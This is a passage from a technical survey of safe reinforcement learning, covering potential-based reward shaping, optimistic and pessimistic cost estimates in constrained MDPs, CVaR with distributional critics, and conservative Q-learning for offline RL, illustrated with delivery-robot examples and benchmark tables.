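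The value bonuses always fell to zero in these experiments, but Wahab and colleagues know of no theory that guarantees this. If a bonus persisted, the designer could remove its effect by leaving b out when the agent chooses actions, since the task critic never learned the bonus.

### Bonuses that preserve the best policy

Some designers keep one critic and restrict the form of the bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a bonus of the form

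$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

never changes which policies are optimal, whatever function Φ of the state the designer chooses. The function is called a potential, and the method is potential-based shaping. Along any path, each potential added at one step cancels against the one subtracted at the next, until only −Φ(s) from the starting state is left. (In tasks that end, the potential must be zero at the end.) Every action in a state therefore shifts by the same amount.

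The critic's estimates still shift. If two actions are worth 10 and 8 and the state's potential is 3, a perfect critic estimates them at 7 and 5, and the designer must add 3 back to recover the task values. If the potential also depends on the action, the agent itself has to make the correction. With true values of 10 and 9 and potentials of 3 and 0, the critic's estimates are 7 and 9, so the worse action looks better. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that the guarantee then holds only if the potentials are removed from the final values.

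Most novelty bonuses don't have this form. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) tested one called E3B, which rewards observations unlike those earlier in the episode. Agents had to find an invisible path by trial and error and remember it. E3B raised one agent's success rate from 16 to 56 per cent when the agent was rewarded only for success, but lowered it from 75 to 61 per cent when the agent was rewarded for each step of progress.

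E3B also corrected overcaution in one experiment. When the researchers added a small penalty for stepping off the path, every agent without a bonus stopped succeeding, even though the penalty didn't change the best policy. Adding E3B raised the success rate to 55 per cent.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) shows how to convert any bonus into a form that preserves the best policies. The agent receives its bonuses during the episode, and at the end the program subtracts them, scaled up to offset discounting. At γ = 0.99, a 1-point bonus earned 1,000 steps before the end requires a deduction of about 23,000 points. Deductions this large may help explain why Forbes and colleagues found that neither this method nor two related ones beat RND alone in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

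Forbes and colleagues' method adjusts a bonus only when the bonus would change which action is best for the task. It beat RND, but its ideal version uses the true optimal values, while a real agent has to rely on its critics' estimates.

Another approach uses a potential that depends on everything the agent has seen, such as the number of different rooms it has visited. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) proves that if such a potential has an upper limit and never falls, the agent can't settle on a policy that maximizes the shaped reward at the expense of the real one. For example, once the agent has seen all 20 rooms of a building, its bonus at γ = 0.99 is −0.2 at every step, whatever it does. The critic's estimate then ends up 20 points below the task value in every state. This doesn't affect the agent's choices, but it would matter to anyone comparing the estimate with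 a fixed threshold.

The designer can also reduce any bonus to zero before training ends, and Forbes and colleagues describe a method that does this in equal steps. It guarantees that the agent's final objective is the task reward, but the critic's value estimates still include the old bonuses until further updates remove them. If the bonuses have added 10 points to every value, each exact round of updates removes 1 per cent of the excess at γ = 0.99, so reducing it to 1 point takes about 230 rounds. States that drop out of the training data keep more of the excess.

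### When a deployed critic still contains the bonus

A deployed critic's value estimates still include some of the exploration bonus if it learned from reward and bonus together and then didn't train long enough on the task reward alone. This can happen because the bonus never reached zero, because stored experience still included old bonuses, or because the agent stopped visiting some states before the critic had unlearned their bonuses. Optimistic initial values similarly leave estimates too high in states the agent has rarely visited.

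The excess is usually largest where the agent has the least experience, and therefore the least evidence about harm. The corridor is worth 10 points, and the passage, where one trip in five ends in a collision, is worth 8. If leftover bonuses add 1 point to the familiar corridor and 10 to the unfamiliar passage, the critic's estimates are 11 and 18, so the robot takes the passage. In training, the novelty would wear off with repeated trips, and the robot would return to the corridor. If the designer has switched learning off, the robot will take the passage every time. An actor network trained on this critic would also choose the passage, even without the critic.

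A separate cost critic would still estimate the collisions correctly, unless someone had made its estimates optimistic too. But an agent that maximizes reward minus λ times cost would weigh the harm against 9 points of false reward. With one collision expected every five trips and a cost of 1 per collision, λ would have to exceed 45 for the penalty to outweigh those 9 points.

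## Optimism about costs and tail risks

Some designers make an agent optimistic about harm as well as reward. The agent assumes the lowest cost that its data allow, tries actions that may be dangerous, and learns which of them are. Other designers make the agent assume the highest plausible cost, which keeps it within its cost limit but can also stop it from ever learning that an action it avoids is harmless.

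### Assuming the lowest plausible cost

Suppose a delivery robot has a cost limit of 8 per episode. A new route has had an average cost of 7 so far, with a margin of error of 3, so its true cost could be anywhere from 4 to 10. The limit allows the robot to use the route if it judges the cost by the lower end of that range, but not if it judges by the upper end.

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) analyses optimism about costs. In each episode, its algorithm OptCMDP considers every model of the environment that fits the data and follows the best policy under the most favourable one. Some policy always looks permissible, even at the start, so the designer doesn't have to supply a safe one. But the agent underestimates danger by design, and it breaks the cost limit while it learns.

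Small violations can add up to more than large ones because they take longer to detect. If the margin of error after n trips is 10/√n and the route's true cost exceeds the limit by g, the robot gives up the route after about 100/g² trips. An excess of 1 lasts for about 100 trips, for a total violation of 100, while an excess of 0.1 lasts for about 10,000 trips, for a total of 1,000. The worst possible total over K episodes is 10√K. Efroni and colleagues prove a bound that grows at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero.

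A bound on total constraint violation is weaker if it lets safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. For example, under a limit of 8 per episode, three episodes at a cost of 12 and four at a cost of 5 add up to zero violation, although the agent broke the limit three times. Efroni and colleagues' bound for OptCMDP counts only the excesses. For their algorithms based on a Lagrange multiplier, which resemble the ones most people use, they could bound only the sum with cancellation.

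### Assuming the highest plausible cost

An agent that assumes the worst and has no data can't do anything. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, therefore assume that the designer knows one policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit. Their algorithm OptPess-LP is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. For each action it uses the cost estimate

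$$\hat c + (1 + HS)\sqrt{Z/n}$$

where ĉ is the average observed cost, n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state and at that step of the episode, H is the number of steps in an episode, S is the number of states and Z is a logarithmic factor. The term HS allows for errors in the agent's model of where its actions lead.

The agent repeats the safe policy until its high estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between the policy's true cost and the limit. From then on, it considers every policy whose high estimate is within the limit and follows the one with the highest optimistic reward. If the limit is 8 and the safe policy costs 4, the robot repeats the safe policy until the high estimate falls to 6. It can then take an unfamiliar route with a high estimate of 40 on one trip in 17, because the average estimate across trips is still 8. As the robot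 gathers data on the route, the route's estimate falls and the robot can take it more often.

With high probability, OptPess-LP never violates the constraint. But the constraint limits the expected cost of each episode's policy, so a single episode can still end in an accident.

The table compares guarantees, leaving out logarithmic factors and terms that matter less as K grows. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always following the best permissible policy. A is the number of actions, N is the number of possible transitions, d is the limit and c₀ is the known safe cost. All the results assume finitely many states and actions, and fixed-length episodes.

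| Algorithm | Known in advance | Regret grows as | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Nothing, but a permissible policy must exist | H²√(SNK) | Grows at the same rate |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | A cost below the limit that some policy achieves | H³√(S³AK)/(d − c₀) | Below a constant, with cancellation |
| OptPess-LP | A safe policy and its cost | H³√(S³AK)/(d − c₀) | None |
| DOPE+ | A safe policy and its cost | H^2.5·√(S²AK)/(d − c₀) | None |

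OptPess-PrimalDual, also by Liu and colleagues, uses the low end of the cost range, as OptCMDP does, but compensates by tightening the limit early in training. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced DOPE+ in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*. Earlier methods allowed for the largest effect a modelling error could have on later costs. DOPE+ uses the variance of those costs instead, which reduces the main coefficient in its safety margin from 2H to 8√H. When the gap between the limit and the safe cost is proportional to H, its regret grows with H at the slowest rate any algorithm can achieve.

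These statements describe growth rates, and the constants are very large. With ten states, four actions, ten steps and a 5 per cent chance that the guarantee fails, OptPess-LP's margin after 10,000 episodes is still at least 4.8 per step, though no step can cost more than 1, so the agent would follow the safe policy the whole time. If the limit were 5 and the safe policy cost 3, the agent would need more than 30 million episodes before it tried anything else. DOPE+ doesn't solve this. In a problem of the same size, one term of its margin alone exceeds 100 million divided by the number of visits.

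### Critics that learn a range of outcomes

To guard against the rare disasters that a limit on average cost permits, an agent needs to know how bad the bad cases are.

A distributional critic learns the whole range of totals that can follow an action. One common kind learns quantiles, the values that a given share of outcomes fall below. To learn the 90th percentile of cost, the training program raises the estimate by nine small steps whenever an outcome lies above it, and lowers it by one step whenever an outcome lies below. The estimate stops drifting when one outcome in ten lies above it. Bootstrapping works as before, except that the target is a range of values, each equal to the immediate cost plus γ times one of the outcomes predicted for the next state.

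CVaR is then easy to read off. For costs, the average over the worst fraction q of outcomes is

$$\text{CVaR}_q = \frac{1}{q}\int_{1-q}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\,du$$

where F⁻¹(u) is the quantile at level u, so the program just averages the highest quantiles. At the doorway where the robot has a one-in-five chance of a collision that costs 1, a critic with ten quantiles should learn eight zeros and two ones. The average is 0.2, the average of the worst half is 0.4, and the average of the worst tenth is 1. With a limit of 0.3, a robot that goes by the average uses the doorway and one that goes by the worst half doesn't.

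### Spread is a poor exploration bonus

A distributional critic predicts a wide range of outcomes for two reasons. The first is epistemic uncertainty. Early in training the agent has little data and its estimates are still far from their final values, but this uncertainty fades. The second is aleatoric uncertainty, the real variation in outcomes, which remains. A designer who uses the standard deviation of the range as an exploration bonus runs into the noisy-TV problem again, because the bonus never fades where outcomes are random.

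In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested an agent on ten gambles. The gamble with the highest mean had a standard deviation of 1, and the others had 5. An agent that chose by mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation kept preferring the noisy gambles, however much data it had. With a multiple of 1, it prefers a noisy gamble unless that gamble's mean is more than 4 points below the highest.

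The same bonus favors actions that risk accidents. The passage earns the robot 12 points, but one time in five there is a collision that takes off 20. Its reward therefore has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 8, while the corridor always earns 10. Adding one standard deviation to each mean gives the passage 16 and the corridor 10, so the robot prefers the passage because collisions make its reward more variable. Unlike a count-based bonus, this one doesn't wear off as the robot gains experience.

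Mavrin and colleagues multiplied the bonus by √(log t / t), where t is the number of steps, which cuts it to 3 per cent of its unscaled value after 10,000 steps. They also measured only the spread above the median. The passage's outcomes above the median are all 12, so its bonus is zero and the robot stays in the corridor. An action with rare large gains would still get a bonus. On 49 Atari games, the method scored 483 per cent more than its baseline on average, with the largest gains in a few hard games. But the decay depends on the total number of steps, so two actions with equal predicted spreads get the same bonus even if the agent has tried one twice and the other thousands of times.

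Another remedy is to randomize the agent's attitude to risk, so that it sometimes favours spread and sometimes avoids it. If the robot adds the standard deviation times a random number between −1 and 1, it takes the passage 37.5 per cent of the time instead of always. This removes the constant bias towards risk, and the robot collects data on both routes. It stops using the passage only when the range has shrunk to between −0.25 and 0.25.

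### Seeking data optimistically to end up cautious

A better bonus depends on how little the agent knows about the bad outcomes. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, built one for agents that maximize CVaR, here the average *reward* in the worst cases. If F(x) is the estimated probability that the total reward is at most x, their operator replaces it with

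$$\max\left(0,\; F(x) - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

for every x below the highest possible total. This takes a share c/√n of the probability from the worst outcomes and gives it to the best possible one.

With c = 0.5 and an agent that judges by the worst fifth of outcomes, the passage's true CVaR is −8, because every outcome in that fifth is a collision. After 4 trips, the operator moves a quarter of the probability, which removes the collisions and raises the optimistic CVaR to 12. This exceeds the corridor's 10, so the robot prefers the passage. The optimistic CVaR falls to 2 after 25 trips and −7 after 2,500, so the optimism fades with more data even though the outcomes stay just as random. If the robot's estimate of the collision rate is accurate, it abandons the passage after eight trips, with 1.6 collisions on average.

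Keramati and colleagues prove that if c is large enough, the resulting estimates are very probably at least as high as the true CVaR for every state, action and risk level at once. The proof covers evaluating a fixed policy in a finite problem, but not learning the best one. Like a bonus in the reward, the operator changes the critic's targets, so the optimism can remain in the estimates for places the agent has rarely visited. With this operator, the optimism directly understates how bad the worst cases are.

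In experiments, the method learned good risk-averse policies faster than agents that explored at random. One test used a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the agent chose insulin doses after meals. The researchers tuned the method on one simulated patient and tested it on three others, with ten runs each. The table gives the share of episodes *during learning* in which the patient's blood sugar became dangerously high or low.

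| Simulated patient | Random exploration (ε-greedy) | Optimistic CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

Optimism roughly halved the harm. Keramati and colleagues attribute this to faster learning, which lets the agent reach a safe policy sooner and spend fewer episodes on bad ones. They recommend the method only where poor outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic, since the agent still has to experience them.

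Cautious learners especially need this kind of push. In *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, Luo and Delage (2026) describe a problem called "blindness to success", which affects methods that improve a policy by learning from its worst episodes. An agent that uses only the worst 5 per cent of 100 episodes learns from five and discards the rest, including any that reveal a way to succeed. If all five end with the same total reward, the update is zero and the agent learns nothing. Luo and Delage add a second term, based on individual quantiles, that lets the agent learn from every episode.

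*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows an agent getting stuck in a small maze. A short path to the goal passes a spot where a guard sometimes stands. This path costs 20 if the guard is there and 2 otherwise, while a long path always costs 4. The cost limit is 5 and applies to the worst 5 per cent of cases. When the guard is there 15 per cent of the time, the short path costs 4.7 on average but 20 in its worst cases, so the long path is the right choice.

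Their baseline, WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic), is a version of SAC-Lagrangian that limits CVaR instead of average cost. In many runs, WCSAC took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated the cost of the long path and stopped exploring, which is another example of the hot stove effect, this time in an agent designed to be more sensitive to high costs.

Their own method, ORAC, adds a separate policy for collecting data. It works as follows:

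1. For reward, take the average of two critics and *add* a multiple of their disagreement.
2. For cost, train several distributional critics. For each quantile, take their average and *subtract* a multiple of their disagreement. Then average the worst quantiles to get an optimistic CVaR.
3. Adjust the price on cost, λ, by adding the optimistic CVaR minus the limit, and never let it go below zero.
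4. Shift the agent's usual action a limited distance in the direction that most improves reward minus price times cost.

Suppose two critics estimate the long path's worst-case cost at 4 and 10. The average of 7 is over the limit, so a cautious agent avoids the path. ORAC subtracts twice the standard deviation (3) from the average, which leaves 1. If λ is 3, the adjusted weight on cost is then zero, and reward alone guides exploration. If both critics estimate the guarded path's cost at 20, nothing is subtracted and the weight rises to 18. ORAC is thus optimistic where the critics' estimates differ but remains averse to paths that both rate as dangerous. The critics train on ordinary targets, so this optimism affects which data the agent collects but isn't built into the estimates.

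| Chance of a guard | Risk-neutral agent: runs that learned the long path | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The risk-neutral agent took the short path every time. With the more frequent guard, ORAC also needed fewer steps on average than WCSAC (230,000 against 308,000), but these averages count each failed run as 500,000 steps. The six WCSAC runs that succeeded must have averaged about 180,000, so ORAC was more reliable in that setting but not faster. The researchers also gave all the agents some help by placing a small reward along the long path.

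The advantage was less clear on larger tasks. In two simulated navigation tasks, most of the differences in reward were smaller than the variation between runs. With a limit of 10 on the worst half of cases, ORAC brought the CVaR in the harder task down from 11.9 to 9.6, but with a limit on the worst quarter, ORAC's CVaR was 12.7, against 11.4 for WCSAC. In a simulation of a building's energy supply with random power cuts, ORAC lost less reward than WCSAC (−1,299 against −1,418) and both stayed within the limit. ORAC aims for a policy that is safe after exploration, but McCarthy and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee safety during exploration.

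### How accurate are tail estimates?

All of this relies on the critic getting the worst cases roughly right, and it has the least data on those. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) proves that if the root-mean-square error over all quantiles is δ, the error in CVaR for the worst fraction q of cases is at most δ/√q. The bound allows for all the error being in the tail, so a critic that looks accurate overall can be badly wrong about the worst cases. With δ = 2, the CVaR could be wrong by up to 4 for the worst quarter of cases and by up to 8.9 for the worst twentieth.

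*Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Groom, Darvariu and colleagues, 2026) measured tail errors directly on a small problem about when to replace a machine. The agent had to maximize its average return in the worst tenth of cases. The paper compared five critics. C51, the oldest, learns a probability for each return in a fixed list. IQN takes a quantile level as input and outputs the corresponding quantile of the return. The other three use flow matching, which trains a network to move random starting numbers step by step until they are distributed like the returns.

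| Critic | Average error in the worst tenth | Runs that found the best risk-averse policy |
|---|---|---|
| C51 | 1.3 | 6 of 6 |
| IQN | 5.3 | 6 of 6 |
| FlowIQN (flow with sorting) | 7.8–8.3 | 5 of 6 |
| Value Flows | 8.6 | 5 of 6 |
| Flow without sorting | 48.1–49.4 | 0 of 6 |

The last critic is FlowIQN without its sorting step. During training, FlowIQN sorts the starting numbers and the outcomes, and pairs the lowest with the lowest. Without sorting, a low starting number may be paired with a good outcome at one update and a bad one at the next, so the network learns something in between and a low number no longer corresponds to a bad outcome. With this critic, the agent chose the policy that is best on average, and more computation at inference time did not help.

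IQN's error of 5.3 did no harm here because the agent only had to rank the options, but it could mislead an agent that has to stay within a cost limit. C51 was also the most accurate in a larger test on a robot manipulation task. Groom and colleagues compared each critic's predictions with 200 simulated outcomes for each of 1,578 situations.

FlowIQN can also underestimate tail risk. When outcomes are random and each recorded step shows only one next state, the critic learns the average of the quantiles of the possible next states. At the doorway, one next state leads to a certain cost of 0 and the other to a certain cost of 1. Averaging these, weighted by probability, gives 0.2 at every quantile. The mean is right, but the critic predicts a cost of 0.2 in the worst tenth of cases, when the true figure is 1. Sorting more samples per step doesn't correct this, but recording several next states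 for the same action would. Groom and colleagues' offline benchmarks were deterministic, so the problem didn't arise there.

Setting the multiplier from measured costs instead of the critic's estimates can limit the damage from such errors. WCSAC sets it from the critic's CVaR, while SL-SAC, the algorithm of Keswani and colleagues, uses the CVaR of the costs in recent episodes. The policy still depends on the critic's estimates of which actions are dangerous.

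SL-SAC kept its average cost below the limit of 25 on all ten benchmark tasks, with five runs each, and had the lowest or tied for the lowest cost on seven. It also trains its reward critics differently, so these results can't be attributed to the multiplier alone. The main comparison reports average costs, although the method is designed to control the worst ones. In a driving simulator with random traffic and a limit of 0.1 per episode, which allows almost no collisions, SL-SAC had a lower cost than the other methods, but every method ended above the limit.

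## Pessimism from fixed data: conservative Q-learning and lower confidence bounds

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from existing records, such as logs of human driving or hospital treatment. Training causes no accidents, but the agent can't correct its estimates by trying actions, so optimism no longer works. Many designers instead lower the critic's estimates for actions that are rare or missing in the data.

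### Why overestimates survive offline

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the critic trains on recorded actions, but its targets use the actions the learned policy would take next. The policy favours actions with high estimates, and estimates are least reliable for unrecorded actions.

Suppose the delivery robot's data contain many trips down the corridor, worth 10 points, and none through the passage, worth 8 because of its collisions. With no data on the passage, the network estimates its value at 14. The policy switches to the passage, which raises the target for the previous step from 9 to 12.6 at γ = 0.9. A few online trips through the passage would lower that estimate, but offline, more training on the same data only spreads the error to earlier steps.

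The optimizer's curse affects even unbiased estimates, so better guesses would not remove the problem entirely. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that with a finite dataset, only a pessimistic estimator can reduce this bias. They construct the least pessimistic one whose chance of overestimating a policy's reward falls at a chosen exponential rate as the data grow. At a rate of 0.005 per recorded step, for example, the chance after 1,000 steps is roughly e⁻⁵, or 0.7 per cent. But computing this estimator is intractable in general, and their algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of states and actions, so larger problems need cruder penalties.

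### The three terms of conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) trains the critic to minimize

$$w\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

D is the dataset, y is the usual bootstrapped target, and w sets the strength of the pessimism. The squared term is the Bellman error, which pulls each recorded action's estimate towards its target. The term with π lowers the estimates of actions that the learned policy would take in the recorded states, and the term with the minus sign raises the estimates of actions in the data. If the policy chooses actions with the same frequencies as in the data, these two terms cancel.

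Kumar and colleagues analyse the method with and without the raising term. For a table of values and a fixed target y(a), setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(a) = y(a) - w\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_D(a)} \quad\text{(lowering only)}, \qquad Q(a) = y(a) - w\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_D(a)} - 1\right) \quad\text{(both terms)}$$

where π_D(a) is the share of the records in that state that contain action a. Suppose 80 per cent of the records use the corridor and 20 per cent the passage, the learned policy takes each half the time, and w = 1.

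| | True value | Lowering only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10 | 9.4 | 10.4 |
| Passage | 8 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Average for the policy | 9 | 7.4 | 8.4 |

With only the lowering term, every estimate is below the true value. Adding the other term makes the corridor's estimate too high and leaves only the policy's average as a lower bound. Kumar and colleagues prefer the two-term version because its bound is closer to the true value. In longer tasks, the penalties from later steps also add up. If the policy's average lost 0.56 points at every step, as it does here, the total loss at γ = 0.99 would be 56 points.

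The bounds cover only states in the dataset and assume that every action has some probability in those states. Any positive w is enough if the targets are known exactly, but with limited data, lucky records can make the targets too high, so w has to be large enough to outweigh the possible error. For the version with both terms, the necessary w grows without limit as the policy approaches the behaviour in the data. If the robot's records happen to contain no collisions and its policy copies them, CQL subtracts nothing and the estimate remains too high.

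The policy must also change slowly during training, or the critic's penalty will apply to a policy that the agent no longer follows. Kumar and colleagues therefore set the policy's learning rate to a tenth of the critic's. Their proofs cover tables, linear models and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general.

### An action with no records

If nobody ever recorded the passage, π_D is zero and the formulas above divide by zero. No Bellman error counteracts the penalty, so the penalty can push the passage's estimate down indefinitely. In the version of CQL that most programs use, the lowering term is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the estimates, which pushes each action's estimate down in proportion to the action's probability under a softmax policy. The table shows how the original guess of 14 falls when w = 1 and the corridor's estimate has time to settle at each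 stage.

| Passage estimate | Softmax policy's chance of taking the passage | Corridor estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 95% | 10.95 |
| 10 | 40% | 10.40 |
| 6 | 2% | 10.02 |

The push fades as the passage becomes unattractive, and the corridor's estimate returns to 10. The robot ends up in the corridor, which is the right choice here. But the passage's estimate would have fallen in exactly the same way if the passage had been worth 30. The final figure only keeps the policy away from the passage. It is no forecast of what would happen there. (A neural network complicates this, because lowering one action's estimate also moves the estimates of similar actions.)

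### How far CQL's predictions were from actual returns

Kumar and colleagues compared each critic's average predicted value with the discounted return its policy achieved, using three datasets for a simulated hopping robot. The table gives the predicted value minus the actual return. BEAR is an earlier method that keeps the policy close to the data instead of lowering its value estimates.

| Dataset | CQL | CQL, lowering only | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics | BEAR |
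|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | −43 | −151 | 3.7 million | 24,000 | 66 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | 15 million | 2,500 | 1,399 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4 |

Only the two CQL versions produced estimates below the actual return. Taking the lowest of several critics' estimates, as TD3 and SAC do, failed completely even with 20 critics. Critics trained on the same dataset have the same gaps in their data, and offline nothing stops their errors from growing. However, these figures are averages over the recorded states, so they don't show that CQL's estimates were low in every state, or in the dangerous ones.

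### From best method to baseline

In 2020, CQL scored far higher than earlier methods on many tasks in D4RL, a collection of offline datasets on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. In the four harder versions of AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to cross a maze, CQL scored between 15 and 61. The earlier methods all scored zero in these mazes, except for one that scored 8 in one maze. When trained on 1 per cent of the recorded play for the Atari game *Q\*bert*, CQL scored about 14,000 and the next best method scored 384.

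That lead has disappeared. In *Minari*, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) regenerated the D4RL data with current simulators and ran six methods on it, with three training runs each. Imitation here means copying the recorded actions without estimating values.

| Task group | Imitation | CQL | Best of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a maze | 58.3 | 76.5 | 85.9 |
| AntMaze | 47.0 | 31.9 | 72.8 |
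| Robot hand turning a pen | 78.4 | 22.8 | 91.3 |
| Robot hand hammering a nail | 53.9 | 0.3 | 57.5 |

Part of CQL's relative decline comes from the regenerated maze data being easier to imitate. In the harder mazes, imitation scored zero in 2020 and between 16 and 37 on the regenerated versions. The hammering result looks like a training failure, since CQL scored 0.3 even on an expert's data, where imitation scored 131.5. CQL's results also depend heavily on w, as Kim and Oh (2026) note in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, so other settings might have done better.

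Other papers from 2026 also report large gaps. The next table compares average AntMaze scores from Kim and Oh, *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026), *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026). The last paper covers only the four harder mazes.

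| Source | CQL | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Oh | 50.6 | 66.3 |
| *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization* | 49.0 | 75.8 |
| *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy* | 43.1 | 79.7 |
| *Improving Diffusion Planners* | 36.4 | 84.5 |

*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy* somewhat understates CQL's performance, because it lists a score of 39.2 for one maze where Kumar and colleagues reported 84.0. The new methods would still be ahead if this were corrected.

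Many newer methods build their policies or critics by flow matching and test them on a harder benchmark called OGBench. On six OGBench tasks, the method in *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averaged 68, against 47 for an earlier flow-based policy. CODAC, a distributional descendant of CQL, is still competitive on some tasks. In *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026), it averages 56 on four two-cube tasks, compared with 74 for the paper's own flow-based critic and 7 for IQL, a popular method that avoids evaluating actions outside the dataset. At least three of the four new AntMaze methods still rely on some form of pessimism. All of these scores measure reward, with no separate measure of harm.

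### Pessimistic value iteration

CQL's penalty depends on how the policy's choices compare with the data's, whatever the number of records. A thousand records and a million in the same proportions give the same penalty, unless the designer changes w. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse a penalty that measures uncertainty directly. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step of the task. At each step it does the following:

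1. Estimate each action's value from the data and the values already calculated for the next step.
2. Subtract a penalty Γ(s,a) that is at least as large as the possible error.
3. Choose the action with the highest remaining value.

The simplest penalty for an action recorded n times is c/√n, which is an exploration bonus with its sign reversed. For the guarantee to hold, the penalties must, with high probability, be at least as large as the errors for all states and actions at once.

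Jin and colleagues split the reward that any learned policy loses, compared with the best policy, into three parts.

- **Spurious correlation** is the overestimation along the path that the learned policy takes. The same lucky records both inflate an estimate and attract the policy to it.
- **Intrinsic uncertainty** is the underestimation along the best policy's path.
- **Optimization error** arises if the agent fails to choose the action that its own estimates favour. It is never positive for an agent that always takes the highest estimate.

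Suppose the robot has 100 records of the corridor, which average 10, and one record of the passage, a lucky trip that earned 12. Without a penalty, it chooses the passage, which actually averages 8, and loses 2 points on average. That loss is the sum of the spurious correlation, 12 − 8 = 4, the intrinsic uncertainty, which is zero because the corridor's estimate is right, and the optimization term, 10 − 12 = −2. With a penalty of 5/√n, where n is the number of records, the passage's estimate drops to 7 and the corridor's to 9.5, so the robot stays in the corridor and loses nothing.

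In general, pessimism removes the spurious correlation, and the remaining loss is at most

$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

where H is the number of steps and π* is the best policy. The bound depends only on how well the data cover the best policy's path. Bad actions with few records no longer matter, so the dataset doesn't have to cover everything.

The intrinsic uncertainty remains, so if the passage were really worth 13, the robot would still choose the corridor and lose 3 points. Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this kind of loss altogether, and that theirs comes close to the smallest possible loss when rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

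When accidents are rare, the robot's choice depends heavily on the constant in the penalty. A constant of 5 was enough after one lucky trip, but after five trips without a collision, which happen a third of the time, the penalty is only 2.2. The passage then scores 9.8 and beats the corridor. The robot can't set the penalty from the variation in its records, because five identical trips show no variation. It needs to know in advance how bad an outcome could be. Trips through the passage earn between −8 and 12 points. For averages over that range, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, gives a penalty of about 24.5/√n at 95 per cent confidence. The robot would then need about 150 trips without a collision before it preferred the passage, and a lucky run that long is practically impossible. But it would also need about 150 trips to accept a perfectly safe passage worth 12.

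### The cost of too much pessimism

An agent that avoids actions with little data will often miss good ones, especially when most of the data come from poor policies. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, mixed expert data with random data for two simulated robots. CQL's performance fell as the random share rose from 50 to 90 per cent, although the 90 per cent dataset still held 100,000 expert steps.

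Their repair first groups similar records, trains more on the rare groups, and penalizes unrecorded actions near those groups more strongly. They give the example of severe bleeding in medical data, which is important but so rare that it can have too little influence on ordinary training. Second, the program multiplies CQL's raising term by 1 + δ, which shrinks the average penalty by wδ. In the earlier table, δ = 0.25 would raise the policy's estimate from 8.4 to 8.7, closer to the true value of 9, but δ = 1 would raise it to 9.4, which is no longer a lower bound.

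The method raised the score on one hopping dataset from 58 to 97 and did better than CQL on most of the mixed datasets, but it did worse on one expert dataset. A large δ made the estimates grow towards infinity and the reward fall to almost nothing, while a small δ made the agent too cautious again. The theorem requires δ to stay below the measured difference between the policy and the data, but the experiments used a constant, so the estimates were no longer guaranteed to be lower bounds.

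Kim and Oh reduce the pessimism by using recorded sequences of up to five steps in the targets, rather than single steps. The critic then estimates the value of a mixture that follows the data's policy part of the time and the learned policy otherwise. Since this mixture stays closer to the data, a smaller penalty is enough, and performance depends less on w. Kim and Oh also prove that the mixture earns at least as much as the data's policy if w is large enough. But the agent deploys the learned policy alone. If the data came from a careful driver and the learned policy is reckless, the estimate partly reflects careful driving that the agent will not do.

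### Cal-QL and the drop when online training begins

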